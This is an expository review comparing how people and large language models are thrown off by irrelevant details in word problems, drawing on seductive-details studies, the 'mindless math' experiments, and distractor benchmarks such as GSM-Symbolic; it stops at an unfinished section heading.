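# Do people and language models get distracted by irrelevant problem details for the same reason?

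## Irrelevant details, and what it would mean to share a mechanism

People and large language models both get more problems wrong when the problems contain irrelevant facts. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Psychologists noticed the effect first. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of children and adults going back to 1979. People and models often make similar errors, but it is harder to say whether those errors come about in the same way, partly because "in the same way" can mean several things.

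A small problem, adapted from one in Shi and colleagues' prompts, shows what an irrelevant detail is. Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. How many apples do they have in all? Anna has 7, so the answer is 12. Adding the sentence "Liz has 4 peaches" before the question doesn't change the answer, even if "they" includes Liz, because Liz has no apples. A solver who adds up all the fruit gets 16.

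The sentence about Liz is a distractor, a detail added to a problem that does not change the correct answer. The answer 16 is a lure, the specific wrong answer that solvers are tempted to give. (Test designers use "distractor" differently, for the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.) Some distractors are entertaining asides in a textbook, which psychologists call seductive details. Others are clauses that seem to call for arithmetic but don't, such as a remark that some of the fruit is small.

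The usual measure of harm is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy without the detail minus accuracy with it, on the same problems. A solver who gets 90 of 100 plain problems right and 70 of the same 100 with distractors has a drop of 20 percentage points. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction from educational psychology between intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, and extraneous load, the difficulty that comes from its presentation. Using the same problems keeps intrinsic load fixed, which isolates the effect of extraneous load.

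An average drop can hide how many problems a model fails in at least one version, though. Shi and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every distracted version of it. If a problem had twenty versions and a solver had a 5% chance of failing each one independently, it would solve all twenty only about 36% of the time.

### Which wrong answer, and on which problem

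A drop in accuracy shows that a change did harm, but not what kind of error it caused. In one test, Gupta and colleagues gave five models prompts that held several word problems, only one of which needed an answer. When they shuffled the problems' sentences together, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompts contained the same information as before. Losing track of the problem and using the wrong number can both produce the same drop.

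A wrong answer can suggest how someone made the mistake. If someone answers 16 to the problem about Elsa and Anna, they probably added the 4 peaches, and if they answer 8, they probably subtracted them. An answer of 11 or 13 looks like an arithmetic slip, and 7 suggests they worked out Anna's apples and stopped. The scheme of student errors in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) also separates slips in otherwise correct work from the choice of a wrong procedure. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for studying students' answers, includes the example of 1/2 + 1/3. A student who answers 2/5 has added the tops and the bottoms separately, but an answer of 1/5 is much harder to interpret.

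Solvers can also get 16 by chance through an unrelated slip, so the right comparison is how often they answer 16 when the problem doesn't mention peaches. Even if they answer 16 more often when it does, that shows only that the irrelevant number affected the answer, not how. A solver might misread "peaches" as "apples", add every number out of habit, or decide that the questioner wanted all the fruit counted.

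Even so, errors are often the best evidence of mechanism. The neuroscientist David Marr held that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) gives an example from his own work on how the brain perceives depth using two eyes. Experiments on human vision persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm was not the one the brain uses. They rejected the algorithm but kept their account of what the brain was computing.

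A second kind of evidence is item-level agreement: how far two solvers fail on the same individual problems, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the share of problems on which both solvers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share to expect by chance. Take two solvers who each get 80% right. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of problems. If they in fact agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance. When Geirhos and colleagues gave line drawings to people and to image-recognition networks, people agreed with one another well beyond chance, while agreement between people and networks was close to zero.

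Kappa in this form counts only whether answers are right or wrong. A person who wrongly answers 16 and a model that wrongly answers 11 count as agreeing, so a good comparison needs the lures as well. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove a shared mechanism, because different procedures can give the same results, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort a list. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

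### Three things a common mechanism could be

People and models may both get distracted by irrelevant details because models learned the habit from text that people wrote. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) applies similar reasoning to analogies, a skill it reports in GPT-3, an early large model. It argues that human writing is full of analogies, that a system probably needs some grasp of them to predict such writing well, and that the model's ability is therefore "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

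A common origin does not make the two systems work alike. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which concerns strategic decisions, attributes human biases to limits on how much people can compute. It argues that a model showing the same biases is recombining examples from its training text, and that no such limit is involved. This position is coherent, but behaviour alone could hardly refute it, because any human-like output that a prompt elicits would count as more recombination. Testing it requires examining how the model produces the output.

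Two systems share a computation when they carry out the same kind of process, however they acquired it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case. People who have to remember several coloured shapes sometimes recall a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. Models that take images as input make similar mistakes, more often when the objects offer more chances for a mix-up. Ku and colleagues infer that both people and models process the objects in parallel, using features that several objects share. A model seems unlikely to have learned this error from captions.

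Finally, people and models could share a reason if they face the same incentive or draw the same inference. Shi and colleagues point out that all the information in exam problems is usually relevant, so using every number is a good policy. A child and a model could both arrive at that policy even if their internal mechanisms had nothing in common.

### Marr's levels

Marr's framework helps to distinguish these. He describes a supermarket cash register at three levels. The top one, the computational level, covers what the machine does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not affect the total. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, including how it represents numbers (Arabic numerals, say) and the procedure it follows (start with the rightmost digits and carry). The implementation level covers the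 physical parts.

Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely", so two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be running the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. So the fact that brains are made of cells and models run on chips does not settle whether they share a mechanism. Conversely, a register that added in binary would give the same totals by a different procedure.

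The top level is unusually easy to examine for language models because engineers chose the training objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Ku and colleagues show how an objective can affect behaviour. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can infer little about current ones from these figures, but this is a clear example of an error explained by what training rewarded.

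People and models may also behave similarly through different processes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) compared 12 models' choices between a standard and a premium product with a theory of how people make such choices. According to the theory, a setting that suggests a treat makes shoppers care more about quality and less about price, so they pick the premium product. Every model picked the premium product more often after such a cue, but sensitivity to both price and quality shifted as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. The human side of this comparison comes from the theory and from earlier consumer research. If both are right, the models' choices shift as people's do, but the models usually weigh price and quality differently.

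Some researchers expect more convergence than this. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics about what language models can teach linguists, defends the view that models and people should tend towards similar mechanisms, and cites parallels between neural networks and the visual system. But Geirhos and colleagues' result, also from vision, suggests that researchers should check whether the mechanisms are similar in each case.

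A common reason belongs at Marr's top level and a common computation at the middle one. A common origin is a claim about history, so it doesn't belong at any level, and two systems that share a history can match at every level or at none.

### Training and looking inside a model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then adjust it, which can mean training it further on selected examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, or rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Because pretraining comes first, a habit that models took from human text should already be present in the base model, where investigators can test for it.

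Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A reasoning model is one that has learned during training to write long chains of thought. In the Elsa and Anna problem, an observer can look for the step where the model includes the 4 in the sum.

The model keeps a state for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the state at a given position, and an attention head is a single component that does this. If the 4 from Liz's sentence affects the answer, attention heads carried it there. Nothing about this operation guarantees that a distracted model has the same trouble as a distracted person, though the name "attention" suggests it.

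Researchers can read these internal states or change them, but only changing them shows whether the model uses the information they contain. In ablation, they switch off a component and see which behaviour changes. Studdiford and Lupyan (*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, 2026) set the output of chosen attention heads to zero to find out which ones make a model's answers resemble people's. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeroing a component can put the model in a condition it never meets in normal use, so some of the change in behaviour may come from that condition rather than from losing the component's function. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off heads at random for comparison.

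Activation patching overwrites some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that state was enough to account for the difference between the two answers.

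This method would suit the fruit problem. If "peaches" in Liz's sentence were changed to "apples" and "they" includes her, the correct answer would be 16. Researchers could copy the model's internal states from that version into the original, one at a time, and note which ones change its answer from 12 to 16. Nobody can do this to a person, so the evidence about people has to come from errors, response times and the effects of giving them less time or more to remember. Any comparison of mechanisms will therefore have better evidence about models than about people.

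### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for the resemblance, and evidence could count against any of them. Some of them could be true together. For example, a model could have learned a habit from human text and carry it out by matching patterns.

- Models inherited the habit from human writing during pretraining. It would count against this if base models rarely gave the lure, and the same models gave it often after later training on answers checked by a program.
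- People and models both match a problem to patterns they have learned, so that a phrase like "in all" sets off adding, whatever the problem's structure. It would count against this if lures stayed just as common when a rewording made the problem look unfamiliar.
- Both make a reasonable pragmatic inference, that is, a conclusion about what a speaker means, drawn from the fact that they chose to say it. Why mention Liz's peaches if they don't matter? It would count against this if solvers gave the lure just as often after a clear warning that some details were irrelevant.
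- Different causes happen to produce similar errors, for instance a limit on how much people can hold in mind and, in models, attention heads that pass along the wrong number. It would count against this if people and models failed on the same individual problems, with the same lures, and went on doing so when both had longer to think.

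## What irrelevant details do to people

Much of the research on how irrelevant details affect people concerns reading rather than problem solving. Teachers and textbook writers often add anecdotes to dry material to hold students' attention. Psychologists call these additions seductive details, and on average they hinder learning slightly. Other experiments, closer to the problem about Elsa and Anna, give people numbers they don't need, which can hurt their performance a lot.

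### Learning from a text with interesting asides

*Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts* (Johnston, 2002) describes an early experiment that Garner, Gillingham and White ran in 1989. They wrote a 162-word text about insects, with three paragraphs that each began with the main idea. A second version added a one-sentence aside to each paragraph, such as the fact that click beetles make a clicking noise as they flip themselves upright. Graduate students read one version and then reported the important information. According to *Inconsistent seduction* (2021), a review of methods in this research, 93% of those who read the shorter text gave all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read the longer one. Readers of the longer text also tended to list the asides as important.

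The asides affected younger readers differently. When Garner's team gave the texts to seventh-graders, the asides made no difference to how many main ideas the children recalled, though they did affect performance on a picture-matching task that depended on finer details. The children recalled more main ideas only when the text marked those ideas as important. They probably missed many main ideas even without the asides, so the asides could not lower their recall much.

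In *How seductive details do their damage*, Harp and Mayer (1998) ran four experiments to find out why seductive details harm learning. Their text described the chain of causes and effects that produces lightning in about 550 words, and the seductive details added another 150. In all four experiments, students who read the details recalled fewer main ideas. They also produced fewer solutions to transfer problems, which ask readers to apply what they have learned to something new.

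Harp and Mayer considered three explanations. The distraction hypothesis is that the details draw attention away from the important sentences. The disruption hypothesis is that they interrupt the chain of causes, so readers fail to connect one step with the next. The diversion hypothesis is that they prompt readers to recall the wrong prior knowledge and organise the whole passage around it. For example, someone who has just read several facts about the damage lightning does may think the passage is about that damage rather than how lightning forms.

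These hypotheses suggest different remedies. If readers are looking at the wrong sentences, highlighting the right ones or telling readers what they are supposed to learn should help. If they are losing track of how the passage fits together, signals that mark its structure should help. Harp and Mayer tried these remedies in their first three experiments, and the harm persisted. In the fourth, putting the details at the beginning made the harm worse and putting them at the end reduced it, as the diversion hypothesis predicts, because a detail at the end comes too late to shape how someone reads the rest. Harp and Mayer concluded in favour of the diversion hypothesis and against the other two.

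Johnston argues that the hypotheses need not be rivals, as this reasoning assumes. Readers can keep only a little of a text active in mind at once. When a sentence doesn't seem to fit, they may hold on to it in case the author explains it later, and so have to drop something else. If they drop a main idea, the detail has drawn attention away from it, and the next main idea has nothing to connect to. The detail also brings related knowledge to mind, which readers can end up using as the basis for understanding the passage. All three kinds of harm could follow from the same limit on memory.

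Later evidence on placement is mixed. In *An Examination of Potential Mediating Factors on the Seductive Details Effect*, Bryant (2010) had 388 undergraduates read six paragraphs on Freud's stages of psychosexual development. Some also read a paragraph of interesting facts about Freud's life. They did worse on a quiz than students who never saw that paragraph if they read it first, but not if they read it last. But Bryant cites a 2001 experiment by Mayer, Heiser and Lonn in which irrelevant video clips had the same effect wherever they came in a presentation about lightning.

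In a second study, with 207 students, Bryant added a diagram that linked the facts about Freud's life to the stages. Students who read the facts without the diagram did worse than students who saw neither, but students who had both the facts and the diagram did not differ significantly from those who saw neither. Bryant took the two studies together as evidence for both diversion and distraction. In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) compared diversion with disruption by changing the instructions given to 247 online learners, and found harm that disruption cannot explain.

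### Length, boredom and the size of the effect

The early experiments also had a design flaw. Adding seductive details made the text longer, by more than 30% in Garner's experiment and about 27% in Harp and Mayer's, and length alone may make people remember less of a text. To address this, Johnston wrote a third version with details that were equally irrelevant but dull. He used one text about lightning and another about the life of a white dwarf star.

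Readers of the plain text recalled the most core content, readers whose text included boring details recalled less, and readers whose text included seductive details recalled the least. Readers given seductive details also spent less time on the core content than the other readers, while boring details made no difference to that time. This fits the distraction hypothesis for the seductive details, but something else must explain why the boring ones also reduced recall.

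Johnston's second experiment tested recognition instead of recall. Readers judged whether sentences had appeared in the passage they read, and those whose passage contained details tended to answer faster and less accurately. They may have judged whether a sentence sounded plausible without checking it against their memory of the passage.

The boring details matter most for a comparison with word problems, because details like Liz's peaches aren't interesting. If only interesting details did harm, this research would have little to do with arithmetic.

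Across many studies, the average effect is much smaller than Garner's 93% against 43%. *Inconsistent seduction* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Rey that pooled 39 studies. In 2020, Sundararajan and Adesope pooled 58 studies with more than 7,500 students and again found that students learned less when a lesson contained seductive details (Washington State University, *Seductive details inhibit learning*, 2020). Sundararajan told Learning and the Brain's blog for teachers that the effect was "fairly small" (*Seductive Details*).

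*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a newer meta-analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, supports that description. It combined 177 effect sizes from 50 studies and found g = −0.16, which means that students who saw the details scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on average than students who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student who saw the details would land at about the 44th percentile of the other group. The effect was strongest for comprehension, then recall, then transfer. The analysis also found that the details did harm mainly by adding extraneous load, and that intrinsic load played no significant role.

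Some conditions make the effect worse. QIC-WD's *Seductive Details in Training*, a summary for course designers, lists static details, paper materials, and learners who know nothing about the subject. It also lists materials that let learners go back, though one might expect those to help. It reports no difference between details at the beginning, middle and end, which counts against Harp and Mayer's fourth experiment. It also reports no effect of how close a detail is to the core content, whereas Indiana Public Media (2021) reports that details do more damage next to a diagram. These conflicting findings are a reason not to rely heavily on any single factor.

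All these studies measure how well people learn from a text, not how well they solve problems. Readers of the lightning passage had to decide what was worth remembering before they saw the test, whereas someone solving a word problem usually has the text in view and a question that determines which facts matter. The errors also differ, because a reader who forgets a main idea leaves something out, while a solver who adds the peaches gives a particular wrong answer. Research on seductive details therefore shows that irrelevant material can impair people's understanding, but it can't show which irrelevant details people will mistakenly use to solve a problem.

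### Sums that a problem doesn't need

The best evidence on lures comes from Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*. They begin by asking how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box that measures three feet in each direction. Of 102 people, 54% multiplied the dimensions and answered 27, and only 26% saw that an empty box contains no dirt.

Their main example is about a shopper called Joey, who goes to the store for some chips. The solver sees three prices, $3.00 for water, $1.00 for the chips and $2.00 for gum, and has to work out how much Joey spent in total. He bought only the chips, so the answer is $1.00. The prices of the water and the gum are distractors, and the lure is $6.00, the wrong answer you get by adding all three prices. In a harder version the prices are $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, so the answer is $0.75 and the lure is $3.50. The solver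 still only has to pick out the price of the chips, but the unnecessary sum is harder.

In Study 1, 1,794 people on the survey platform Prolific each answered one of three problems, with either easier or harder numbers. In the pens problem, Billy has 4 pens and gives away 2 pencils (28 and 9 in the harder version), and the question is how many pens he has left. In the boxes problem, a man packs 10 rolls of toilet paper into boxes of 5, and 2 boxes fill a crate (288 rolls, 12 to a box and 6 boxes to a crate in the harder version). The question is how many boxes he fills, which takes one division, but people are tempted to do a second, unnecessary one to work out the number of crates.

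| Problem | Numbers | Correct answer | Lure | Answered correctly | Gave the lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Easier | $1.00 | $6.00 | 73% | 23% |
| Chips | Harder | $0.75 | $3.50 | 58% | 37% |
| Pens | Easier | 4 | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Pens | Harder | 28 | 19 | 72% | 27% |
| Boxes | Easier | 2 | 1 | 92% | 7% |
| Boxes | Harder | 24 | 4 | 72% | 24% |

The predicted wrong answer, or lure, was given by 21% of participants and made up 91% of all errors. Lawson and colleagues had registered the lure for each problem in advance, so they could not choose a common wrong answer after seeing the results. Hardly anyone would reach $3.50 by misreading or miscopying 75 cents. The people who gave that answer had correctly added three prices in a problem that required no addition.

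Harder sums tempted more people, which is odd, because if the errors came from laziness, a sum that takes more work should put people off. Lawson and colleagues also tried a version with letters in place of prices. Joey buys chips again, and the packets of three snacks carry the letters C, A and T. The question is what he sees when he looks down. The answer is C, but 34% said "cat". When the letters came in the order C, T, A, only 3% said "cta". People gave the tempting answer less often here when it was harder to put together, whereas with sums they gave it more often. But correct answers rose only from 41% to 49%, so most of the people who would have said "cat" seem to have given a different wrong answer.

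### Why harder sums tempt more people

People given an easy sum may do it, have time left to check their work, and then notice that the sum wasn't needed. Or they may understand the problem properly before they start. Study 2 tested both possibilities with 602 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another online platform.

Participants chose three prices from menus before they saw the chips problem, which then used those prices. Half chose from round numbers, and the rest chose from awkward ones such as 1.05 and 3.80. With the awkward numbers, 68% gave the lure and 17% gave the correct answer, compared with 53% and 37% with the round numbers. So the effect did not depend on an experimenter picking suspicious-looking prices. However, the experimenters still wrote the sentence that lists the water and the gum, so participants could have assumed that those items mattered.

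Afterwards, participants described what they had done. If easy sums left more time for checking, more people with round numbers should have reported adding the prices and then discarding the total. The share was 13% in both groups. But 34% of people with round numbers said they had not added anything, compared with 18% of those with awkward ones. Nearly nine in ten of those who answered correctly said they had done no sum. People who got it right mostly seem to have understood the question from the start. Such reports are fallible, though, and some people may not have mentioned a sum they did early on and dropped.

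Suspicion of a trick did not explain the difference either. People read the first sentence about 1.6 times on average, whether the numbers were round or awkward. Among those who reread it, 73% of the round-number group and 65% of the awkward-number group said they thought the experimenter might be tricking them, a gap that chance could easily produce. People who reread the sentence answered correctly more often, but this advantage was smaller when the sum was harder.

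Study 3, with 797 people on Mechanical Turk, tested eight sets of prices. Half the participants saw the usual problem, and the other half saw a version in which Joey buys all three items, so that adding is correct. In this second version, the easiest sum took people about 20 seconds and the hardest about 43. Across the eight sets, the longer the sum took in the second version, the fewer people answered the usual problem correctly (a correlation of −0.86).

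With the easiest prices, 98% of people answered correctly when Joey bought everything, and 66% did when he bought only the chips. With the hardest prices, the figures were 88% and 41%. So most people could do the arithmetic, but many failed to notice that the question didn't require it.

Lawson and colleagues think that numbers in a problem lead people into a familiar routine of calculating, and that planning and doing the sum takes attention away from understanding the question. This resembles Harp and Mayer's diversion hypothesis, since in both cases a detail leads people to adopt the wrong framework and work diligently within it. If they are right, the errors come from effort spent on the wrong task, and telling people to try harder might only make them calculate more carefully.

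It is less certain why harder sums distract people more. In a supplementary study, people rated harder sums as both more effortful and more impressive to do. Either could be the cause, and the ratings can't show which because they rise together. The trend also reverses when the sums get hard enough. With prices of $3.13, $2.43 and $7.26, 63% of people answered the chips problem correctly, compared with 46% for the moderately hard prices from Study 1. A very unpleasant sum may prompt people to look at the question again.

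### What counts as a human baseline

In supplementary studies, Lawson and colleagues gave participants a numeracy test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions, such as the bat-and-ball problem, that have tempting wrong answers. People who scored higher on either test gave fewer lures, but harder numbers affected high and low scorers to a similar degree. The participants in the three main studies were adults, with average ages in the mid-to-late thirties, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for schoolchildren.

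These rates are also not typical of arithmetic problems in general, because Lawson and colleagues designed the problems to tempt people into wrong answers. When they tried nine other problems, harder numbers made lures more common in seven, but the change was statistically significant for both lures and correct answers in only three. They expect most problems not to show the effect. The participants were also paid between 18 and 31 cents, and higher pay might have made them more careful or might only have made them put more effort into adding up the prices.

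People's error rate varies even on a single problem. When the chips problem used prices of $3, $1 and $2, 73% of people answered correctly in Study 1, 66% in Study 3 and 58% in a further test. When people in Study 2 picked their own round prices, 37% answered correctly. The platform, wording and procedure varied between these tests, and any of them could have contributed.

The three main studies also lack a version that mentions only the price of the chips. Presumably almost everyone would get that right, but without it nobody can calculate how much the irrelevant details lower accuracy. The version in which Joey buys everything is a useful check on people's arithmetic, but it can't replace the missing version because it is a different problem with a different answer.

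A model that answers $6.00 has made the same mistake as 23% of the adults in Study 1, and one that answers $3.50 to the harder version has made the same mistake as 37% of them, so neither error is unique to models. The only way to find out whether people make the same errors as a model on a new problem is to give them that problem in the same words and record which wrong answers they choose. Gupta and colleagues call the effects of presentation on models "analogous" to those on people, but they don't report human scores on the same prompts. Accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the sentences of word problems, which showed that the models were fragile, but people might have found the shuffled problems just as hard.

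## What irrelevant details do to language models

Researchers can easily give a model the same problem with and without an irrelevant detail, a comparison the studies of the chips problem never made with people. They can run thousands of such pairs, and the model doesn't remember one version when it gets the other. Since 2023, tests like this have found drops in accuracy ranging from a few percentage points to more than sixty.

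### One added sentence

Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They chose problems that a model could solve with at least one kind of prompt, and added one irrelevant sentence to each before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 13 tickets in total, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence might give somebody's shoe size.

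Most of the tests used Codex, an early OpenAI model. When the prompt included one worked example, Codex solved 95% of the plain problems and 72.4% of those with an added irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell less, from 94% to 77.5%, when the prompt told Codex to break each problem into smaller questions.

On the stricter measure, which requires success on every version of a problem, Codex with the better prompt solved just 18 of the 100 problems, or 19% of the 94 it could solve without an added sentence. Each problem had about 40 versions. If Codex had failed each version independently 22.5% of the time, it would almost never have solved all 40 versions of a problem, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain problems.

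Some of the drop may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. Codex solved only about 60% of a wider sample of GSM8K with the same worked example, so the 100 chosen problems probably included some that it could barely solve. Any change of wording might have caused errors on those, and testing a harmless rewording would have shown how often that happens.

The content of the irrelevant sentence mattered, though. With the worked-example prompt, Codex solved 80.7% of problems when the sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, such as Jeanne's neighbour. It made less difference whether the irrelevant number was similar in size to the others.

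Some of the wrong answers were not lures. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With three different prompts, Codex answered $96, $960 and $192. Only the $960 answer used the 10 from the added sentence. To get $96, Codex counted one bar a month, and to get $192 it counted two. The added sentence seems to have disrupted the solution even when Codex didn't use its number.

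Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Replacing the worked example with one that contained a distractor helped about as much. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could find the right answer to nearly every problem, but not reliably.

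### Clauses about the things being counted

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used details that are harder to dismiss than a sentence about shoe sizes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. They then added what they called NoOp clauses, which look relevant to the problem but require no operation.

In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's total is 88, and the smaller ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two quite different models, Llama3-8B and o1-mini, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The rest of their working was correct, so this is a clear case of a lure.

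The table shows average accuracy for some of the models they tested, first on the templates without a NoOp clause and then with one.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
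| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report a drop of "up to 65%", which is the drop for Phi-3-mini in percentage points. The figure is consistent with a comparison to the model's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K problems. The two o1 models were early reasoning models, and o1-preview had the smallest drop.

Even o1-preview sometimes used irrelevant details in its calculations. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies costing $291, and a clause adds that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what he should pay now, the model took 10% off and answered $261.90. In another, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. This error is easier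 to excuse because the clause is part of the question, and a reader could think the question is about the food that remains.

Worked examples helped much less here than they did with Codex. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no NoOp clause. Accuracy stayed about the same, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Giving models eight other problems whose solutions correctly ignored a NoOp clause made no difference to Llama3-8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's accuracy. A model may be able to learn from an example to skip a sentence about someone else's peaches, but that wouldn't help it decide whether small kiwis count.

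Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, perhaps because similar statements in their training data required an operation. The kiwi error fits this explanation, but a model could also make it by assuming that the small kiwis must matter. The error doesn't distinguish models from people either, since many adults made a similar one on the chips problem.

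### Adding distractors one at a time

These benchmarks add one detail to each problem, so they can't show what happens as the number of details increases. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, wrote a program that generates problems with any number of distractors.

The program begins with a dependency graph, a diagram in which each quantity is a point and arrows show which quantities depend on which. For example, the Arts Campus might have 3 T&T supermarkets, and the Science Park might have 1 more Zion Market than that. If the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has, the path to the answer runs from the 3 to the 4. The program then adds quantities that lie off this path. It might give the Arts Campus 2 more seafood shops than the Science Park has Zion Markets. The number of seafood shops depends on the answer but isn't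 needed to find it. Finally, the program writes each relationship as a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

Because the program has the correct path, it can check each step of a model's working as well as the final answer. The main measure is step accuracy, which counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses only quantities the model has already worked out. On five-step problems, step accuracy for xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Scores were already low with one distractor, which suggests that the strict marking or the artificial style of the problems also lowered them.

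Yang and colleagues describe the error rate $E$ as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$:

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

A larger $\delta$ means that each extra distractor does more harm. For Grok-3-Beta, $\delta$ was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. At those values, doubling the number of distractors raises the error rate by about 8% on two-step problems and about 40% on five-step ones.

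The exact values are doubtful, however. Grok-3-Beta's step error on five-step problems was 57% with one distractor. With an exponent of 0.49, the formula predicts an error above 100% with four distractors, so it can't describe step accuracy over the whole range. The general trend is still clear enough from the scores.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 of their problems, varying the number of distractors. On new problems of up to 15 steps, the model's step accuracy depended heavily on how many distractors its training problems contained.

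| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training with many distractors removed most of the harm without lowering accuracy on plain problems. It also worked better than training with a mixture of light and heavy distraction. The model trained without distractors sometimes made arithmetic errors even when it had chosen the right quantities. These errors resemble Codex's errors about the soap.

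This result counts against the idea that the design of such models makes distraction inevitable. But the same program generated the training and test problems, so the small model may have learned how that program writes distractors. Its advantage over the model trained on plain problems also shrank on problems longer than any in training. On those with 16 to 22 steps and distractors, it scored 18.6%, compared with 13.2% for the other model.

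### Text with no connection to the problem

A distractor that mentions the same people or objects as a problem could plausibly be needed to solve it. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked instead for short texts that would mislead a model when attached to any mathematics problem.

Rajeev and colleagues automated the search for distracting text. One model rewrote problems, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve them, and a third model checked the answers. They used V3 because it is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. They then gave the rewritten problems that V3 got wrong to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which also got about a fifth of them wrong. From these, they picked three texts that made sense alongside any problem and tested them on 225 new problems.

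R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three texts led to an error, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If its ordinary errors were random, three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to recur on the same problems, but 1.5% is still not a fair baseline. Individually, one text doubled R1's error rate, one multiplied it by 1.7, and one made no difference. These ratios are rough, because 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

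The most effective text hinted at a possible answer, so it was more like a bad suggestion than an irrelevant fact. The texts also made R1's responses longer, at least doubling their length in 16% of cases.

Rajeev and colleagues assume that people would ignore such texts, but they didn't test this. People checked that the altered problems still had the same correct answers, but nobody measured how often a person would get them wrong. The assumption is plausible for a stray remark about another subject, but much less so for a hint at the answer.

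### Five ways to make a prompt harder

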